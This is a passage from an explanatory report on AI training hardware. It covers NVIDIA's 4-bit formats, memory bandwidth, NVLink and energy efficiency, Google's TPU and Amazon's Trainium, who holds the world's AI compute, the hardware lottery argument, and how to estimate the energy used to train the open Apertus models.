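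A 4-bit format has only 16 codes. In the one that NVIDIA uses, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To make this usable, NVIDIA's NVFP4 format divides a matrix into groups of 16 numbers and stores a scale for each group, along with one for the whole matrix. Here are four numbers from a group whose largest is 0.24. The scale is 0.24 / 6 = 0.04:

| Original number | Divided by the scale | Nearest 4-bit value | Number after rounding |
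|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 6 | 6 | 0.24 |
| −0.11 | −2.75 | −3 | −0.12 |
| 0.09 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.008 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The small groups limit the rounding error caused by unusually large numbers. If the whole matrix shared a single scale, one entry of 6 would set that scale to 1, and all four numbers in the table would round to zero. Even with separate scales, the errors here are around 10 percent, and the smallest number rounds to zero.

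NVIDIA reports that trained models running in NVFP4 are often within about 1 percent of their accuracy with 8-bit numbers. Maintaining accuracy is harder during training, because a training run rounds new gradients at every step, while a trained model's weights need rounding only once. Gradients also vary far more in size than weights usually do.

There is much better evidence on how well training works with 16-bit numbers than with 4-bit ones. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats, and partly to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025. NVIDIA is also fairly cautious in its own planning figures from June 2026. In a comparison for scientific computing centers, it assumes 8-bit numbers for training two large language models and the 16-bit format bfloat16 for training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.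 It uses the 4-bit format NVFP4 only for running a model.

NVIDIA promotes its 4-bit format, NVFP4, for training, and lists a separate NVFP4 training speed for Rubin, its newest GPU generation. It also projects that Rubin could train a model with 10 trillion weights using a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell would need. These figures describe speed and don't show that a network trained in 4 bits would be as good as one trained at higher precision.

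Tirumala and Wong note that layers differ in how well they tolerate short number formats, and say that one of NVIDIA's remedies is to choose the format for each layer separately. A training run described as 4-bit or 8-bit may therefore do a good deal of its arithmetic in longer formats, which makes it slower than the chip's rating for the short format suggests.

### High-bandwidth memory

Faster tensor cores also need data faster. The layer described in the first section, with a batch of 100 examples, did 83 calculations per byte. The V100 can move 0.9 trillion bytes per second, which limits that layer to 75 trillion FLOP per second, or 60 percent of the chip's peak. The H100's peak is eight times as high, but its memory bandwidth is only 3.7 times as high, so the layer would run at most 3.7 times as fast and leave more than two thirds of the H100's arithmetic capacity unused.

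GPU makers get this much bandwidth by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the GPU in the same package. The short distance allows far more connections. The V100's memory interface is 4,096 bits wide, compared with 384 bits on the M40, an NVIDIA GPU with ordinary graphics memory, so each of the V100's connections has to carry only about 1.8 billion bits per second. According to NVIDIA, HBM also uses less power than ordinary graphics memory.

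Memory makers have had trouble supplying memory as fast as NVIDIA wants. NVIDIA first announced a memory bandwidth of 13 trillion bytes per second for Rubin and later raised the target to 22 trillion. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 trillion because suppliers were struggling to meet the target. NVIDIA still gave the figure as 22 trillion in June and July 2026 but had lowered it to 19.2 trillion by November.

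Rubin's memory moves 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so the chip must do about 417 calculations for each 16-bit number it moves to keep its tensor cores busy. With 8-bit numbers it must do 911, because the arithmetic is more than four times as fast while the memory delivers only twice as many numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes 667 calculations per number, which could keep the tensor cores busy in 16 bits but not in 8.

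Tensor cores do not speed up the small steps between matrix products. If matrix products take 90 percent of a program's running time and become ten times faster, the program takes 19 percent as long as before, and the other steps make up more than half of that. One of these steps is softmax, which turns the attention mechanism's scores into proportions and calculates an exponential for each score. NVIDIA describes softmax as a possible bottleneck. Between Blackwell and Rubin, it doubled the speed of 32-bit exponentials and quadrupled the speed of 16-bit ones.

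### NVLink

Large networks need many GPUs, which have to exchange gradients or parts of layers at every step. NVIDIA introduced NVLink in 2016 to connect GPUs directly instead of through the slower PCIe bus. On the V100 it carries 150 gigabytes per second in each direction.

Take a network with 1 billion weights, in which every GPU holds a full copy and processes 2,000 tokens per step. At 6 FLOP per weight and token, that is 12 trillion FLOP. The 16-bit gradients take up 2 gigabytes, and each GPU has to send them at least once. At peak speeds on a V100, the times are:

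| Task | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on ordinary 32-bit units | 764 |
| Arithmetic on tensor cores | 96 |
| Sending the gradients over the bus (16 gigabytes per second) | 125 |
| Sending the gradients over NVLink | 13 |

A program can send some gradients while it calculates others. When the GPU uses its ordinary units, even the bus is fast enough to keep up with the calculation. Tensor cores finish the arithmetic before the bus has delivered the gradients, so the GPU has to wait.

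NVIDIA has increased NVLink's bandwidth roughly in step with its chips' arithmetic speed. The total for both directions rose from 300 gigabytes per second on the V100 to 600 on the A100, 900 on the H100 and 1,800 on the B200, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* and NVIDIA's V100 paper. NVIDIA now lists 3,000 for Rubin, down from the 3,600 it listed in June.

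In Rubin systems, NVLink connects the 72 GPUs in a rack. Traffic to other racks goes over a network that gives each GPU 450 gigabytes per second, less than a sixth of what NVLink provides. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest exchanges within a rack. This is one reason NVIDIA packs so many GPUs into each rack, although doing so makes them harder to cool.

### More work per joule, more watts per chip

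The next table compares NVIDIA's main data-center GPUs since 2017, using 16-bit tensor core speeds. Training normally uses dense matrices, so the table leaves out NVIDIA's higher figures for sparse matrices, which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing FLOP per second by watts gives FLOP per joule.

| GPU | Year | Trillion FLOP per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Rated watts | Trillion FLOP per joule |
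|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 (80 gigabytes) | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.35 | 700 | 1.41 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
| B200, version for GB200 systems | 2024 | 2,500 | 8 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 1,800 to 2,300 | 1.7 to 2.2 |

The speeds and power ratings for the A100 through the standard B200 are NVIDIA's figures as listed by AnandTech, and those for the GB200 version come from Lockwood. Rubin's power is less certain. NVIDIA's specifications don't include a rating for a single GPU, but the company assumes 1,800 watts in its June comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2,300 watts.

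On either figure, Rubin does no more 16-bit work per joule than the B200. NVIDIA put most of the improvement into shorter formats. SemiAnalysis calculates that Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are about 3.5 times those of the GB200 version, while its 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times that version's. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 does 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule, the standard B200 4.5 trillion, and Rubin between 7.6 and 9.7 trillion. Moving from the B200 to Rubin would therefore save a company little or no energy on arithmetic if it has to train in 16 bits, but could save about half if it can train in 8 bits.

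Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes a longer trend, in which efficiency doubled about every two years. The table shows a slower rise of 27 percent a year from the V100 to the standard B200, partly because it starts with a chip that already had tensor cores. Measured from the P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores and did only about 0.07 trillion FLOP per joule in 16 bits, the rise is 54 percent a year.

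Over ten years, a single NVIDIA GPU became a thousand times faster at running neural networks, and by Dally's breakdown, most of the gain came from redesigning the chips. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of about 16, and more complex instructions, such as those for tensor cores, contributed 12.5. Skipping zeros in sparse matrices contributed a factor of 2. Better manufacturing processes, which had driven much of the earlier progress in computing, contributed only about 2.5. Number formats can't keep shrinking for long, since there is little room below 4 bits.

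Power per GPU rose along with efficiency. Rubin's peak 16-bit speed is 32 times the V100's. If Rubin is rated at 1,800 watts, a factor of 6 comes from higher power and a factor of 5.3 from more work per joule. Part of the increase in power comes from putting two large chips in one GPU package, as the B200 and Rubin both do. The B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, or 500 per chip, which is less than the H100's 700.

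The power rating also depends on how fast the manufacturer chooses to run the chip. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, so its power use rises more steeply than its speed. NVIDIA noted in 2017 that a V100 could reach 75 to 85 percent of its full performance on 50 to 60 percent of its rated power. At 80 percent of the speed and 55 percent of the power, it would do about 45 percent more work per joule. Data-center owners often prefer full speed anyway, because a GPU that runs slowly costs as much to buy.

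When electricity is the limit, it makes more sense to run chips more slowly. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA now also publishes figures for a whole 100-megawatt site. The site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which NVIDIA fits within the power limit by running them at more efficient settings. That leaves 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. NVIDIA gives the site's 16-bit speed as 160 quintillion FLOP per second, but this is exactly 40,000 times the peak of one GPU, so it probably overstates what the site could sustain.

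Better efficiency hasn't reduced the electricity that training takes, because companies have used it to do more computing. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers did 34 percent more work per watt each year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs doubled annually.

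## Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as alternatives to the GPU

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are AI accelerators, chips used mainly for neural network arithmetic. Unlike the GPU, neither began as a graphics chip. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and Anthropic uses Trainium to train its Claude models, so comparing these chips with GPUs helps to show which of the GPU's advantages mattered.

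Google began discussing special hardware for its data centers in 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). For years it decided against the idea because the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on spare CPUs. Google changed its mind in 2013, when it forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition networks would double the computing its data centers had to do. It designed, built and installed the first TPU within 15 months. The chip could only run trained networks, and Google went on buying GPUs to train them.

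### The systolic array

The main part of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbors. It is called systolic because data moves through it one step per clock cycle, like blood pumped by a heart.

The product AB from the first section shows how it works. It had two examples, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and four weights, which the chip loads into a 2 by 2 grid:

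$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\7&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights stay in place while the examples move through the grid from the left. The first number of each example enters the top row, and the second number enters the bottom row one cycle later. In every cycle, each cell multiplies the number from the left by its own weight and adds the sum from above. It then passes the new sum down and the original number to the right.

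| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 0) | Bottom left (weight 1) | Bottom right (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 + 2 × 1 = **4** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 0 = 0 | 6 + 1 × 1 = **7** | 0 + 2 × 3 = **6** |
| 4 | | | | 0 + 1 × 3 = **3** |

The results in bold leave through the bottom of the grid. Because of the one-cycle delay, each number in the bottom row arrives at the same time as the sum for its own example.

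Fetching two numbers separately for each of the eight multiply-adds would take 16 reads from memory. The grid needs only eight, one for each weight and each input, and it never sends the unfinished sums to memory.

A larger grid saves more memory reads because it uses each input more times. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so it read each input once and used it 256 times, while the matrix instruction of NVIDIA's V100 uses each number four times. Jouppi and colleagues chose the TPU's design because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic. With all 65,536 cells busy at 700 million cycles per second, the chip could do 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers.

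A larger grid isn't always faster. One of Google's networks used matrices of 600 by 600 weights. The TPU split each matrix into nine blocks, which took 18 microseconds in total. A grid of 512 by 512 cells would need only four blocks, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. Most of the larger grid's cells would have no useful weights to multiply.

The array also needs very little control circuitry. The TPU had no caches, branch prediction or switching between threads. Control took up 2 percent of the chip, compared with 37 percent for data memory and 30 percent for arithmetic.

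### Fifteen times as fast as a GPU

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95 percent of the work it did in Google's data centers. They compared it with an 18-core Intel CPU and with one of the two chips on an NVIDIA K80 card, both of which Google used at the time.

| Network | TPU speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of TPU's peak | Speed compared with the GPU |
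|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 12.3 | 13% | 16.7 |
| Fully connected, second | 9.7 | 11% | 60.0 |
| Recurrent, first | 3.7 | 4% | 8.0 |
| Recurrent, second | 2.8 | 3% | 1.0 |
| Convolutional, first | 86.0 | 93% | 25.4 |
| Convolutional, second | 14.1 | 15% | 26.3 |

On an average weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU. It did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU, or 14 to 16 times as much when the host server's power is included.

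Slow memory limited the TPU's speed on four of the six networks. The chip could read only 34 billion bytes of weights per second, so it had to use each one-byte weight about 1,350 times per read to keep the array busy. The first fully connected network ran in batches of 200, so it used each weight only 200 times per read and could reach at most 15 percent of the peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues measured 13 percent. They calculated that the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed and added only about 10 watts.

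These results are weak evidence about training, because two of the TPU's advantages applied only to running networks. One was its 8-bit number format. The K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, and training at the time used floating-point numbers.

The TPU's other advantage came from a deadline that training runs don't have. Google's developers wanted answers within 7 milliseconds, which forced the GPU to use small batches. On the first fully connected network, the GPU produced 13,461 answers per second in batches of 16, while the TPU produced 225,000 in batches of 200. In batches of 64, the GPU produced 36,465 answers per second but missed the deadline, taking 8.3 milliseconds. Without the deadline, the TPU's lead on this network falls from 17 times to less than 8.

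Jouppi and colleagues also mention NVIDIA's newer P40 GPU, which Google could not yet buy when it installed the TPU. The P40 reached 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the TPU's peak.

### TPUs that train

A training chip has to update the network's weights, which the first TPU treated as fixed. It also needs a number format that can represent small gradients, and enough memory for intermediate results. TPU v2, which Google released in 2017, had bfloat16 arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory. Google trained the first Gemini models on two later versions, TPUv4 and TPUv5e, according to the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023). It trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on TPUv4 chips in several data centers.

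Since then, TPUs and GPUs have become similar in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates a TPUv7 and NVIDIA's standard B200 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents each. This figure is a chip's advertised peak rate with 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, not a measured speed.

Google's own documents confirm that it uses TPUs for its leading models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) both list TPUs as the training hardware, and Google DeepMind reports the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that it had trained Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots, on TPUs. That model builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for hardware details, so it presumably trained both on TPUs.

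Most developers of closed models, whose weights are not public, reveal less about their training hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38 percent of the closed ones. Any count of leading models by chip type therefore depends heavily on which developers disclose their hardware.

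### Trainium and the New Carlisle site

Amazon designed its own chips to gain more control over its supply and to offer its cloud customers something cheaper than NVIDIA's GPUs. Those GPUs cost up to $40,000 each, Fortune (2025) reports, and a single data center may need tens of thousands. The largest customer for Amazon's chips is Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested $8 billion.

The current large installations use Trainium2. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes separate modules on the chip for linear algebra, which includes matrix multiplication, and for developers' own code. Amazon combines four servers of 16 chips each into an "UltraServer," whose 64 chips exchange data over a connection called NeuronLink. NVIDIA uses NVLink to let the 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data.

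Amazon said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using this hardware to train Claude models and for other work, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025). This is good evidence that Trainium can train leading models. But Anthropic also uses NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, so any particular Claude model may not have been trained on Trainium alone. Hugging Face lists Amazon's own Nova Pro model as trained on both Trainium and NVIDIA hardware.

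The main Trainium site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks first by IT power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (November 2026), with an estimated 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* identifies the chips as Trainium2, based partly on an October 2025 interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana. Epoch AI put the site at 300,000 H100-equivalents and 398 megawatts at that time, which works out to about 60 percent of an H100's peak speed and about 800 watts of IT power per chip.

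*AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) gives a figure of 1 million Trainium2 chips across sites in three states. Constellation Research reports 500,000 in use and 1 million expected by the end of 2025.

New Carlisle has since grown to 818,000 H100-equivalents, or 789 per megawatt. Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee with NVIDIA GPUs, has more computing capacity and uses less power. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt there, about 50% more than at New Carlisle. Anthropic and Amazon have built the largest site by power with a chip that does less computing per watt than NVIDIA's best. A lower price or better availability could make up for that. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,050 per megawatt for the extension planned for 2028, assuming it uses the newer Trainium3.

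### Who makes the world's computing capacity

NVIDIA's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the end of 2025 at about 5 million H100-equivalents, around a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these were TPUs, which implies that TPUs made up roughly a fifth of the total.

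Amazon's share is harder to determine because Epoch AI's Trainium figures rest on indirect evidence and a few analysts' reports. Epoch AI has less confidence in them than in its figures for any other maker. All these shares also include chips that run models for users, so they don't show each maker's share of training alone.

NVIDIA's share could grow. Epoch AI expects the company to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 23 million H100s. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 had the capacity of about 20 million H100s.

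Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend series is the main alternative to NVIDIA there. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter as many as NVIDIA, but with less than 4 percent of the computing capacity. The newest Ascend chip, the 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of NVIDIA's H100, which came out in 2022.

US export controls cause much of this gap. They keep advanced manufacturing machines out of China, so NVIDIA's supplier can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as Huawei's can. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI believes this is why one version of the Ascend 950 uses slower, cheaper memory. It also believes Huawei intends that version for processing the user's text, which needs less bandwidth than generating the reply.

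Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in NVIDIA's racks. This uses a lot of power for the computing it delivers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, with older Ascend chips, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. That is 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 40 percent less than at New Carlisle.

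The same controls have protected Huawei from competition in China. In 2025, Huawei overtook NVIDIA as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed, but this happened after official NVIDIA exports paused, so its sales don't show that customers prefer its chips. Epoch AI predicts in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable, badly documented and full of bugs.

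Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. In the largest example, the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

### Three explanations for the GPU's lead

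The GPU's many arithmetic units suit matrix multiplication, which explains why researchers moved from CPUs to GPUs. It does not explain why they chose GPUs over chips designed for neural networks, which already existed in the 1990s and fitted the task even better.

Jouppi and colleagues describe a chip called T0, which researchers used in 25 workstations for speech recognition from 1995. It trained networks 20 times as fast as an ordinary workstation of the time. Its designers found that 16-bit numbers were too short for training, and that training in batches made up for the extra time longer numbers took. Ten years later, the GPU program by Steinkraus and colleagues was only 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code. On technical fit alone, the successors of T0 should have won out over GPUs.

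The second explanation is that games paid for the GPU's development, as Steinkraus and colleagues argued in 2005. A chip made for 25 workstations cannot earn enough to fund its successor. Hooker (2020) estimates in *The Hardware Lottery* that a new generation of chip costs $30 to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. She concludes that the early neural network chips failed because they had no consumer market.

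Google considered custom chips in 2006 and rejected them. It built one quickly after 2013, when it expected to need enough computing to justify the expense. The chip used a systolic array, a design that was already well known in 2006, so the decision changed because of greater demand rather than a new technique.

Demand from gaming explains much less about today's chips, because neural networks now bring in enough money to pay for chips designed for them. Nvidia added tensor cores to the V100 and its successors to meet that demand, and Google and Amazon can finance new generations of the TPU and Trainium without selling graphics cards.

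The third explanation is software. By the time rivals appeared, most researchers were using frameworks that worked best on NVIDIA's GPUs, and Intel's Xeon Phi failed largely because it lacked framework support. The TPU avoided this problem because Google also controlled TensorFlow. The six networks in Google's tests each took 100 to 1,500 lines of code, and the same code could run on a GPU or a TPU. Microsoft had meanwhile put FPGAs in its data centers, but programmers had to write long programs in a circuit-design language to get the best performance from them.

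Adapting software costs about the same for a thousand chips as for half a million, so it is less of an obstacle for a very large buyer. If the work costs $50 million and each rival chip saves $5,000, a laboratory that needs 1,000 chips would lose $45 million by switching, while a company that needs 500,000 would save almost $2.5 billion. This fits who has switched, since Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers and Anthropic buys enough computing to make the effort worthwhile. A university group with a few servers has much less to gain.

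Huawei's difficulties also suggest that software matters, though less clearly. Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming system, CANN, far less mature than CUDA and expects Ascend chips to reach a smaller share of their rated speed as a result. But Huawei also has slower chips and too little memory, so it is unclear how well it would do with good software alone.

The second explanation is the strongest for the years up to about 2013, when GPUs were cheap, improved quickly and had no serious competitor that anyone could buy. Software matters more after that. Technical fit was necessary throughout, but the TPU shows that it was never unique to the GPU. Training needs fast matrix arithmetic, enough memory bandwidth and fast connections between chips, and several companies can now supply all three.

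### The hardware lottery

Hooker's main argument is about research ideas, which she says win the "hardware lottery" when they succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out backpropagation (the method behind the backward pass) and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field accepted deep networks only decades later. She attributes most of the delay to CPUs, which moved data too slowly for large matrix products. Meanwhile, many researchers worked on symbolic AI, which uses logical rules written by people. Those rules suited the programming languages LISP and Prolog, and Hooker thinks this helped keep the approach popular.

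She expects specialized chips to make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a design from 2017, were meant to recognize objects from new angles better than convolutional networks do. The unusual operations between their layers run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A researcher who wants to test such an idea at scale has to accept slow training or write special code, and may well choose a more conventional idea instead.

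The theory is hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware. Capsule networks may have stayed rare because they run slowly, or because they wouldn't have been better even if they ran fast.

Her account of the lost decades also leaves out the shortage of labeled data. AlexNet's developers considered such data essential to their success, and better hardware in the 1990s would have helped less without a collection like ImageNet.

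Chipmakers also design hardware around ideas that work. Google built the TPU, and NVIDIA added tensor cores, for networks that had already proved useful. In 2020, Hooker predicted that chips would soon support compression methods they then handled badly, such as removing unimportant weights, because there was wide agreement that these methods worked. NVIDIA's GPUs can now skip zeros in some sparse matrices. Hooker's argument is therefore weaker for ideas that have found commercial uses, but an untried idea must still be shown to work on existing chips first.

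Recurrent networks are mixed evidence on whether a model's fit with the hardware determines how widely it is used. They made up 29 percent of the work on Google's TPUs in 2016, even though the two in Google's tests reached only 3 and 4 percent of the chip's peak performance. Transformers, which suit both GPUs and TPUs far better, later replaced them in language models.

Competition between chip makers does little to widen the range of ideas researchers can try. TPUs, Trainium and GPUs all devote most of their resources to matrix multiplication, because demand for it is highest. Hooker notes that a chip pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years, so designers have reason to avoid operations that only a few researchers need. A developer of capsule networks, for example, would gain little by moving from a GPU to a TPU.

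## The energy used to train Apertus, an open model

Developers of closed models rarely publish how many chips they used or for how long, so outsiders can only guess how much electricity training took. This is easier to check for Apertus, a family of open language models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer used for the training. The technical report on version 1.0, *Apertus* (2025), gives enough detail for a reader to redo the energy estimate. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) does the same for version 1.5.

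### GPU-hours times watts

The simplest estimate multiplies the time the GPUs ran by the power they drew. The usual unit of time is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU in use for one hour. The logs for version 1.5 show about 2 million GPU-hours, and Xu and colleagues assume an average of 560 watts:

$$2{,}000{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours}\times 560\ \text{watts}\approx 1.1\ \text{gigawatt-hours}$$

On Alps, each GPU shares an NVIDIA GH200 module with a CPU, and the 560 watts cover both. Nobody has published a measured average, but CSCS limits each module to 660 watts, so the true average can be at most 18 percent above 560.

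The team made version 1.5 by continuing to train the two models of version 1.0, which have 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on text, images and sound. The larger model took 1.5 million of the GPU-hours and the smaller one 225,000, although it processed twice as many tokens. Training both models to handle longer texts took the rest.

Version 1.0 needed much more energy. Its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, covered 15 trillion tokens and took about 5 gigawatt-hours for the larger model. Xu and colleagues describe both estimates as logged GPU-hours times 560 watts, but the one for version 1.0 used projected hours. The logs for that version show around 6 million GPU-hours, which would give 3.4 gigawatt-hours. Because they omit failures, downtime and the time it took to load the model, the team instead estimated how long the run would realistically take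 once everything worked, including overheads. Their estimate was 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or 5 gigawatt-hours.

The 1.1 gigawatt-hours for version 1.5 leave out:

- some training phases that are missing from the published log
- post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant
- evaluation, and small test runs that compare design choices
- time when GPUs were reserved but idle
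- network switches, storage and cooling, since the 560 watts cover only the modules.

Over the whole project, CSCS allocated 9 million GPU-hours, four and a half times the logged amount. At 560 watts, that comes to 5 gigawatt-hours. This total is a better guide than the logged figure to the energy needed to develop such a model, but it is rough, because the allocation also served related work and the GPUs didn't necessarily run at full power for every allocated hour.

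### FLOP divided by speed

Without published GPU-hours, an estimate can start from the number of calculations:

$$\text{energy}=\frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{achieved FLOP per second}}\times\text{watts}$$

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about fifteen times as much computation as the larger Apertus 1.0 model needed. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak rate does about 400 trillion FLOP per second, so the run would take about 69 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 GPUs. If each GPU drew its full 700 watts, the GPUs would use about 49 gigawatt-hours.

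Apertus 1.0 can be used to check this method. *Apertus* gives the larger model's pretraining compute as 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its training speed as 723 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, each GPU performs about 325 trillion FLOP per second, a third of its peak. The formula then gives 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the 6 million in the logs, and 3.2 gigawatt-hours. The energy estimate is lower than the 5 gigawatt-hours because the speed is for a run without interruptions.

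The main stages of the larger version 1.5 model took 1.5 million GPU-hours, according to the logs. They would have taken 1.0 million at the speeds that Xu and colleagues report for the longest uninterrupted part of each stage. The extra time came from starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures. One stage ran in 65 separate segments.

Assuming too high a speed can distort an energy estimate far more. In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) examined whether Brazil and Mexico could train a model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and estimated that training it on H100s would use 893 megawatt-hours. They assumed that each chip would run 8-bit arithmetic at 55 percent of its peak speed, or 1,104 trillion FLOP per second, which is more than three times what Apertus achieved with 16-bit numbers. At the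 Apertus speed, their calculation would give about 3,000 megawatt-hours.

### From the chips to the whole site

The 49 gigawatt-hours in the example cover only the GPUs. To include everything else, Epoch AI multiplies the GPUs' power by three estimated factors, which together come to 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts at its grid connection for each watt its GPUs draw.

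| Part of the site | Factor | Source of the factor | Share of total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | | | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as CPUs | 1.53 | Specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack | 22% |
| Other computing equipment, such as switches between servers | 1.14 | NVIDIA's reference design for GB200 clusters | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses and lighting | 1.4 | Average of two estimates, 1.44 and 1.35 | 29% |

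The shares are calculated from the factors. For each watt the GPUs use, the rest of the server uses 0.53 watts, other computing equipment uses 0.21, and cooling and losses account for 0.70.

For the example, the factors give nearly 120 gigawatt-hours, which is probably too high because all three describe a site at its maximum load. The last factor is the PUE at that load, while the energy used in a month-long run depends on the average PUE. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the average at Google's data centers was between 1.09 and 1.12 when the company trained several language models in 2019 and 2020. Epoch AI also points out that one type of chiller can be up to twice as efficient as another. The factors are therefore better suited to sizing a site's grid connection than to calculating a run's energy use.

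Using all three factors also requires a starting figure that covers only the GPU. The 560 watts for Apertus 1.0 already include the CPU, which the first factor would count again, so multiplying the 5 gigawatt-hours by 2.44 would give too high a total, 12 gigawatt-hours. If the starting figure comes from a meter on the whole server, only the second and third factors apply. If the meter also covers switches and storage, only the third applies.

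### What servers draw in practice

Rated power is a poor substitute for measured power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference using power readings from servers with eight H100 GPUs. Some readings came from Brookhaven National Laboratory and the rest from a cloud company's submission to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts, of which the eight GPUs account for 5.6.

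| Training job | Servers | Hours | Average kilowatts per server | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama language model, 13 billion weights | 1 | 8 | 7.79 | 76% |
| GPT-3 benchmark, 175 billion weights | 64 | 0.95 | 7.67 | 75% |
| Image network, batches of 4,096 | 1 | 5.25 | 5.76 | 56% |
| Image network, batches of 512 | 1 | 26.8 | 4.60 | 45% |

No job averaged more than 76 percent of the rated power. Even a stress test that kept all the GPUs and CPUs busy reached only 8.4 kilowatts.

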